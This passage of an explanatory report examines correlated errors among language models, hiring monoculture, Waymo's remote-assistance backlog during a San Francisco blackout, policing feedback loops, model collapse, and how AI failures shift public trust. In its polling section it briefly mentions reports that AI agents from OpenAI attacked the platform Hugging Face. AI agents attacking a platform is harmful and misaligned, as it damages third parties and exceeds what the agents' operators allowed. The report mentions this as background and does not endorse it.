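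The conditions always hold in the ranking model used here, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They can fail in other models. Under another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, the firm hiring second did better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses may also be modest. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the firms' hires were worth about 4% less, and in the example above the loss is about 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture, in which many organisations rely on one algorithm, does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Both papers are theoretical. Kleinberg and Raghavan also count only the value of the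 people hired, and the one-in-ten figure may matter more to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

### Different models, same wrong answer

Employers could buy from different vendors, but this helps less if the vendors' models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

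Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A buyer who chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get less of a second opinion than expected.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models share data or parts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But the cause matters little to someone using one model to check another. Suppose the council officer asks two chatbots the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 100 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 50. If she looks up the rule only when they disagree, she misses 30 errors. If the chatbots' errors were independent, and each question had three equally tempting wrong answers,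 she would miss only about three.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on a narrower subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, yet a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models erred independently and were each right just 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

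Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none, although some of these applicants may have been poor fits for the job.

Sharing a model also had advantages in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. Sharing also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to be hired when firms shared a model, and seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

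The firms made the best hires when each used a leading company's latest model, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones. Among the groups using language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. An employer may therefore do better with an accurate model that resembles its competitors' than with an inaccurate one that differs.

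### The San Francisco power cut

When many copies of a system run into trouble at once, they can also overwhelm the people who support them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. Traffic lights across the city went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for a reply added to existing congestion.

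Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to a California regulator. The first lights failed around noon but caused the cars no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo had to retrieve the rest manually.

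The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some local reports probably counts stops rather than cars. Even with fewer cars, the consequences were serious. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

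This can happen even to a company that seems to have plenty of staff. In a simplified example, suppose 800 cars make an average of ten requests a minute in total, each request takes one worker one minute, and 20 workers are on duty. If the cars need help independently of one another, more than 20 requests will arrive in only about 0.2% of minutes. But if the lights fail and requests rise to 40 a minute, the queue will grow by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars will be standing in the road, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes.

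Reports of the actual staffing differ. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 were available at any given time. If Waymo employed only 70 in total, far fewer would have been on duty that evening.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Software and management are harder to separate than this suggests. It may be sensible for one car to stop and request help when it is uncertain, but the company had given hundreds of cars the same rule, and its staff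 could not answer all the requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This should work better than hiring a few more operators, because it reduces the number of requests. But the changes only address blackouts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's fireworks celebrations. The mayor then wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides for public safety reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

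### How an error shapes the next model's data

When five employers use the same hiring model and it wrongly rejects an applicant, they may never find out, because none of them sees her work. If they had judged her separately, one of them would probably have hired her and recorded her good work. If the vendor trains the next version on these employers' records of the people they hired, that version will learn about the kinds of people the old one selected and almost nothing about the kinds it rejected.

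The error shaped a decision, which shaped the data that the next model learned from. The radiotherapy model changed patients' outcomes, whereas a hiring decision may also determine which outcomes anyone records.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) studied this problem in software that tells police where to patrol. The software learns partly from the crimes officers find on patrol, which they can find only where they go. The researchers used a mathematical model to prove why police may keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

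An invented city with two districts shows the steps. The north has 10% more crime than the south.

1. Police start by dividing their patrols equally, and in a week they find 55 crimes in the north and 50 in the south.
2. The software learns from these records and divides the next week's patrols in the same ratio, 1.1 to 1.
3. The north now has 1.1 times as much crime and 1.1 times as many patrols, so police find 1.21 times as many crimes there as in the south.
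4. The software treats 1.21 to 1 as the new ratio of crime, and the next week's patrols follow it.

The ratio of northern to southern patrols grows by 10% each week. After ten weeks, the north has 2.6 times as many patrols as the south, and after 24 weeks nearly ten times as many, although it still has only 10% more crime. Every record is accurate in that officers did find those crimes. The error is treating the number of crimes they found as the number that happened.

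Ensign and colleagues found that crime reports from residents weaken the runaway effect but cannot remove it entirely. The reports help because people can report a crime whether or not police are nearby. Suppose residents of the invented city also report 55 crimes a week in the north and 50 in the south. The north's share of patrols then settles at about 55%, instead of the 52% that its crime rate justifies.

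The researchers also show how to change the software's input data so that it can learn the true crime rate. One simple correction is to count crimes found per patrol. If officers make 80 patrols in the north and find 88 crimes, and make 20 in the south and find 20, the rates are 1.1 and 1. This works only while police still visit both districts often enough to measure a rate. Likewise, employers who share a model could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom it rejected. They would spend some time on poor candidates, but they might find some whom the model had wrongly rejected.

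The policing proof concerns a simplified model, and real patrols might also prevent crime or move it elsewhere. The proof doesn't show how far such loops have distorted policing in particular cities, and police records alone can't show this either, because patrols affect what gets recorded.

### Model collapse

Text generators can also learn from earlier models' output, because people publish so much of it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*). The later models lost rare material first and eventually produced much worse output, which the researchers called model collapse.

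Suppose 1% of real letters about parking concern ambulances. A model learns this perfectly and writes 100 new letters, each with a 1% chance of being about an ambulance. The chance that none of them is about an ambulance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model learns only from those 100 letters, it can't learn that such cases exist, and neither can any model trained on its output. A sample of 100 letters is very unlikely to miss a common subject.

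The paper led to predictions that AI-written text would ruin future models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but that developers could avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding the new output to it. In the example, the original letters about ambulances would still be available to every later model. Keeping the old data is closer to ordinary practice, since developers have little reason to throw away good data. Both papers rely on mathematics and controlled experiments with small models, so they cannot show exactly how much machine-written text a large commercial model can tolerate.

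Keeping the original data does more to preserve rare material than to keep out a particular false claim. Suppose one web page has the parking rules with the correct deadline of 28 days, while 50 others have letters based on the faulty template, with a deadline of 21 days. A model that learns which text is likely may well give the deadline as 21 days. A developer who tried to remove machine-written text might still keep the letters, because they come from a council and people signed them.

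## What visible failures do to public trust

When a newspaper reports that the council's letters gave the wrong deadline, a reader might lose trust in the text generator that produced the date, in AI systems generally, in the officer who used the software, or in the council that sent the letters. A failure can lower trust in any one of these without affecting trust in the others. Trust spillover occurs when the failure of one system, person or institution changes trust in another.

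What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. A resident who no longer believes her council's letters still has to deal with the council about a parking fine. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Yet the share who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to about a third.

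### Why trust can be badly matched to reliability

The public can react only to the errors it hears about. Suppose two systems each produce 10,000 outputs. The first makes 500 errors, and people notice 1% of them, or five. The second makes only 100 errors, but people notice half of them, or 50, so the more accurate system has ten times as many known failures.

The patients that the first Epic sepsis model missed could not affect anyone's trust in it until an outside team counted them.

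The kind of error also affects trust. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AIs, and so read too much into an AI's failure at an easy task. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word looks stupid, but the mistake may reveal little about how well it summarises a contract.

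### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes used simple statistical models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well past students had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

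The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's results, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Choosing the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts.

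People who had seen the results of both sets of forecasts were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen the model's results. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points. In the three other studies that made this comparison, the gap was roughly 13 to 24 points. One of these asked people to choose between the model and a stranger, so the effect does not depend on pride in one's own forecasts.

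Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it at work, though in one study chance could explain the difference.

Participants' estimates of the model's accuracy suggest that they did not simply judge it unfairly. In the largest study, 1,036 people forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The researchers asked them how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

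| Forecaster | Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate by people who had seen that forecaster's results | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Both estimates fell by half but remained far too high, so people who lost faith in the model were correcting an unrealistic expectation. Their mistake was to choose a forecaster they thought less likely to be exactly right. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they had not seen its results, compared with 55% if they had.

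People's confidence ratings also didn't match their choices. After seeing the model's results, people were on average about equally confident in the model and in the human forecaster, but most of them chose the human. People seem to have needed clearly more confidence in the model than in the human before they would bet money on it.

One explanation is that people expect a person to learn from mistakes, and participants rated humans as better at this than the model. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) concluded from seven studies that people often avoid algorithms because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn. They also concluded that emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduces this aversion. A fixed statistical formula does not learn from its last forecast, so participants may have been right about this model, although it was still more accurate than they were.

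Another remedy is to let people adjust the output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. This would help if people are avoiding a good system, but their adjustments could also make its answers worse.

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the amount people would pay for an AI tool fell by less than its error rate justified, so these experiments do not show that people always overreact to a machine's errors. The participants were deciding what the tool was worth to them and had no human alternative to choose instead. A visible error may damage trust most when people have a familiar alternative, even a worse one.

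### From one system to another

People who use a public agency usually can't choose whether a person or a program handles their case, but they can decide whether to apply, and they may make that decision after reading about a failure elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants to test how far people generalise from one government system's failure to other systems.

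In one study, participants read an article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation and half that a person had. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. Other studies used different benefits and groups of people. The last column of the table gives the effect size d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

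| Failure and participants | Number | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online volunteers | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks, people in technology | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online volunteers | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

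The effect is consistent but moderate. With a d of 0.35, a randomly chosen person who read about the algorithm will expect more failure than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. People who scored well on a 16-question test of AI knowledge generalised as much as those who scored badly.

Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as much the same but see other people as individuals. To test this, they told some participants that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. The rating for expected failure of the second algorithm then fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person. However, the explanation almost gave participants the answer, so the result shows that people can be persuaded not to generalise, but not why they do it.

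None of these groups read about a system that had worked. Some participants may have expected algorithms to fail before they read the article, so the ratings don't show how much the article changed their minds.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four further experiments in which an AI system's errors affected people's opinions of other AI systems more than a person's comparable errors affected their opinions of other people. It offers a different explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from errors. If this is right, telling the public that a faulty system came from another supplier would help less than showing that someone had fixed it.

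Two other papers extend the finding beyond government. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly. According to Biswas and colleagues, these people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Richardson and colleagues link this to a loss of belief in what people and AI can achieve together. Willingness to use an algorithm is closer to behaviour than a rating of trust is, but in a survey it is still only a stated intention.

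*The AI Double Standard* (2024) examines how one agent's bad behaviour affects moral judgments of its group. This spillover also happens with humans. In earlier research cited by the paper, people held a criminal's biological relatives partly responsible for the crime. In the paper's first experiment, bad behaviour by a chatbot and by a human assistant damaged opinions of their groups about equally. In the second, the agent had a name and a less specific role, and the damage spread to other AIs but not to other humans. The double standard therefore depends on how people encounter the agent and may not appear in every setting.

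Some generalisation is sensible because competing products often share errors, as Toups and colleagues found in their audit. Longoni and colleagues argue, though, that different agencies' systems are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies build their own or hire various contractors. Someone who hears that one chatbot invents court cases has good reason to check the citations from another, but much less reason to distrust the software that predicts when a lift will need repairs.

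An algorithm's failure may discourage people from seeking help they need. In a nationally representative sample of 299 Americans, participants who read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits than those who read about a person's failure (d = 0.27). The effect on applying for family benefits was about twice as large among 201 people who had young children or were pregnant (d = 0.55). Participants were responding to an imagined situation, and a parent who can't pay the rent would probably apply anyway, but even a small fall in applications would hurt some families.

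Human oversight removed the extra distrust of algorithms. When 304 participants considered a second state's disability benefits, their average rating, where higher meant more distrust, was 5.39 for an algorithm working alone, 4.60 for a person, and 4.30 for an algorithm assisting a person who made the final decision. The public may be too easily reassured, because an agency could earn this trust without giving its staff enough time to check the algorithm's output.

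### When a human expert fails

A failure can also change trust in the people who work with AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Each watched a video of a technician who made either two errors or none. Depending on the group, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked with an AI that monitored the scan automatically. Every error was caught, and the final scan was always good.

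The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advice, for a total of 323 participants. Even though the final result was good, participants trusted the expert less after errors, rating trustworthiness at an average of 68 out of 100, compared with 79 after a faultless performance. They were also less willing to use the expert again, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale after errors and 5.6 without them.

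The expert's errors hardly affected trust in the AI. Among the 219 people who saw an AI at work, those errors explained about 5% to 7% of the otherwise unexplained variation in trust in the expert, but 0.1% or less of that in trust in the AI. In the medical experiment, people rated the AI as slightly more trustworthy when the technician had made errors, perhaps because they saw it catch a mistake. Trust in the expert and AI as a team fell a little, but chance could explain that.

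These results suggest that people direct their distrust at whoever made the mistake. However, the researchers analysed trust in the expert and trust in the AI separately. They did not run an interaction test, which would show whether the errors affected one significantly more than the other. A clear effect on one measure and an unclear effect on another can arise by chance even if the true effects are similar. Even so, the gap here is large enough to make a real difference likely.

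The AI in this experiment never made a mistake, so the results also do not contradict the studies of spillover between algorithms. In most of the cases in earlier sections, a machine was wrong and a person failed to notice. The experiment did not test whether viewers would blame the technician, the AI or both in such cases.

Opinions also depended on how the AI was used. In the medical experiment, people rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the scan automatically (5.7 out of 7) than when he used only a reference book (4.6), whether or not he made errors. When he asked the AI for help, the score was 5.0, not clearly different from the score with the book. A hospital could therefore make its staff look more expert by changing how the software appears to patients, without improving the staff or the software.

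### Whom people blame

Blame and trust are different. Someone may think an algorithm bears little blame for a wrong decision, since it had no intentions, and still refuse to use it. Research on blame is divided. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person, and more forgiving of a company when an algorithm had caused the harm. *The AI Double Standard* cites others in which people blamed AIs more than humans for moral harm. The studies describe different harms and may define blame differently.

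When software makes a mistake at work, people often blame whoever was supposed to control it rather than the software. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, surveyed 514 workers in fields such as construction and manufacturing. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) describes an experiment within the survey. Workers saw a safety procedure that contained a mistake and were randomly told that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and somebody had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

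When the mistake in the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% of workers blamed the company's leaders, another 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The share who blamed either leaders or the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when somebody had reviewed the AI draft.

If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could easily explain the difference between 56% for the unreviewed AI draft and 49% for the human one. The 17-point difference between the unreviewed and reviewed AI drafts is more convincing. On this evidence, workers object more to a missing review than to the use of AI.

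The result contrasts with the Wharton survey of business leaders, in which about a quarter held the employee who used the AI responsible for a serious error. The questions were different, but managers and workers may also tend to blame each other.

In TRADESAFE's survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, but only 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals agreed. Workers may not see some reviews, but safety professionals ought to know about them. If the safety professionals are right, many leaders are relying on a check that does not exist. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is responsible for errors in these documents. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in workplace safety, and people who choose to answer a survey about it may be unusually worried.

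### The Cruise collision

The way an organisation explains a failure can damage trust as much as the failure itself. Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, is a clear example. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

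Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had responded, and the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. In findings published in January 2024, Exponent concluded that the car had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, which is sensible after a minor collision with another car but was disastrous with a person underneath.

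The day after the collision, Cruise staff met local, state and federal officials. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they planned to play the full video and rely on it instead of explaining what happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its account to journalists. Quinn Emanuel did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators, but it criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the more favourable finding calls for caution.

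On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

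Some of these consequences have one clear cause. The malfunction led Cruise to recall 950 cars to change their software, which it would have had to do even if it had told regulators everything at once. Its incomplete account led to separate penalties in 2024, when Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over its crash reports and to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report.

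It is harder to tell how much of the suspension was a response to the malfunction and how much to Cruise's silence about it. California let the service continue for three weeks and acted after it learned of the dragging, so officials might have been punishing the silence. But the dragging was itself the malfunction, and if staff had described it on 3 October, the department might have suspended the permits that week on safety grounds alone. A full account would at least have let Cruise argue for its repair to officials who still believed what it told them.

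The closure is even harder to blame on either, because it came more than a year later and General Motors gave business reasons for it. Cruise lost time and customers during the suspension while its rivals kept driving, so the suspension probably contributed, but Cruise was also losing a great deal of money and might have closed anyway.

The regulators did not extend their distrust to every driverless car. Waymo kept its permits, California approved an expansion of its service in March 2024, and by late 2025 the company had hundreds of cars in San Francisco. But officials can examine each company's record in detail, which most newspaper readers don't have time to do. Waymo's growth shows that many people were willing to ride in its cars, but it doesn't measure how many would refuse.

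### False headlines under the BBC's name

An organisation can lose trust over an error it had no part in. In December 2024, some iPhone users saw a notification under the BBC's name that falsely said Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The error came from an Apple feature that used AI to shorten phone notifications.

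The BBC complained. More false summaries followed, including one that named the winner of the world darts championship before the final had been played. In January 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news apps.

The BBC had checked its story, but Apple's software then rewrote the headline and sent it to readers unchecked. BBC editors could not see what appeared on each phone. A reader who believed the false headline and later learned the truth could reasonably blame the BBC, unless she knew how the feature worked.

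In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. A missing or misleading source counted as a significant problem, so an answer could have one without containing a false statement. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, so another panel might have been more lenient.

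In BBC research on British audiences, just over a third of adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of the news, and almost half of those under 35 did. When people saw errors in the summaries, they blamed news providers as well as AI developers, even if the mistake was made by an AI assistant that the news providers don't control.

The research measured what people said about errors that researchers had pointed out to them. In daily life, a reader might never notice the error, so she would be misinformed but think no less of the BBC. She might also forget which broadcaster the assistant had cited. The research is therefore better evidence of whom people blame than of how much trust the BBC has lost.

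A broadcaster can do little about this alone, since a correction on its own website may not reach people who saw the false version elsewhere. Apple controls what the screen shows, so it could label each summary as its own work, which would show readers who was responsible for an error. It could also link to the original headline so that readers could check the summary.

### What polls can show

A poll taken after a well-known failure can describe opinion but can rarely explain it. TRADESAFE surveyed its workers in September 2026, after widespread reports that AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the platform Hugging Face. Of those workers, 63% said they would trust a safety policy less if they knew AI had partly written it, and 34% said their company was adopting AI for safety work faster than it could oversee it.

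None of this shows that the news about AI agents made workers more suspicious. The survey asked about safety documents, and there is no earlier survey of the same people to compare it with. Workers also had more direct reasons to be suspicious. More than a third had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as a missing hazard step, and a fifth reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss.

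American concern about AI was high well before 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were concerned rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. A poll in autumn 2026 that found half of Americans worried would therefore not be evidence that the summer's incidents had any effect.

A small difference between polls taken before and after a failure is weak evidence that the failure changed public trust. If each poll questions 1,000 randomly chosen people, and about half give a certain answer, a difference of up to about 4.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A larger change could still come from something else that happened between the polls, such as news of job losses or an election campaign.

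Pollsters sometimes compare people who have heard of an AI failure with people who haven't. Any difference in trust may not come from the failure, because people who follow AI news probably differed from the others beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads about a failure, as Longoni and colleagues did. Their experiments can show whether reading about a failure changes trust, but only in answers given minutes after reading one article. To learn whether the effect lasts, they would have to question the same people again months later and check whether they had stopped using any AI tools.

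The wording of a poll question also matters, because a person who says she distrusts "AI" might mean the chatbot on her phone, the company that makes it, or her employer's use of it. Separate questions about each would show which of them a failure had led her to distrust, and asking what she used last week would show whether the failure had changed her habits.
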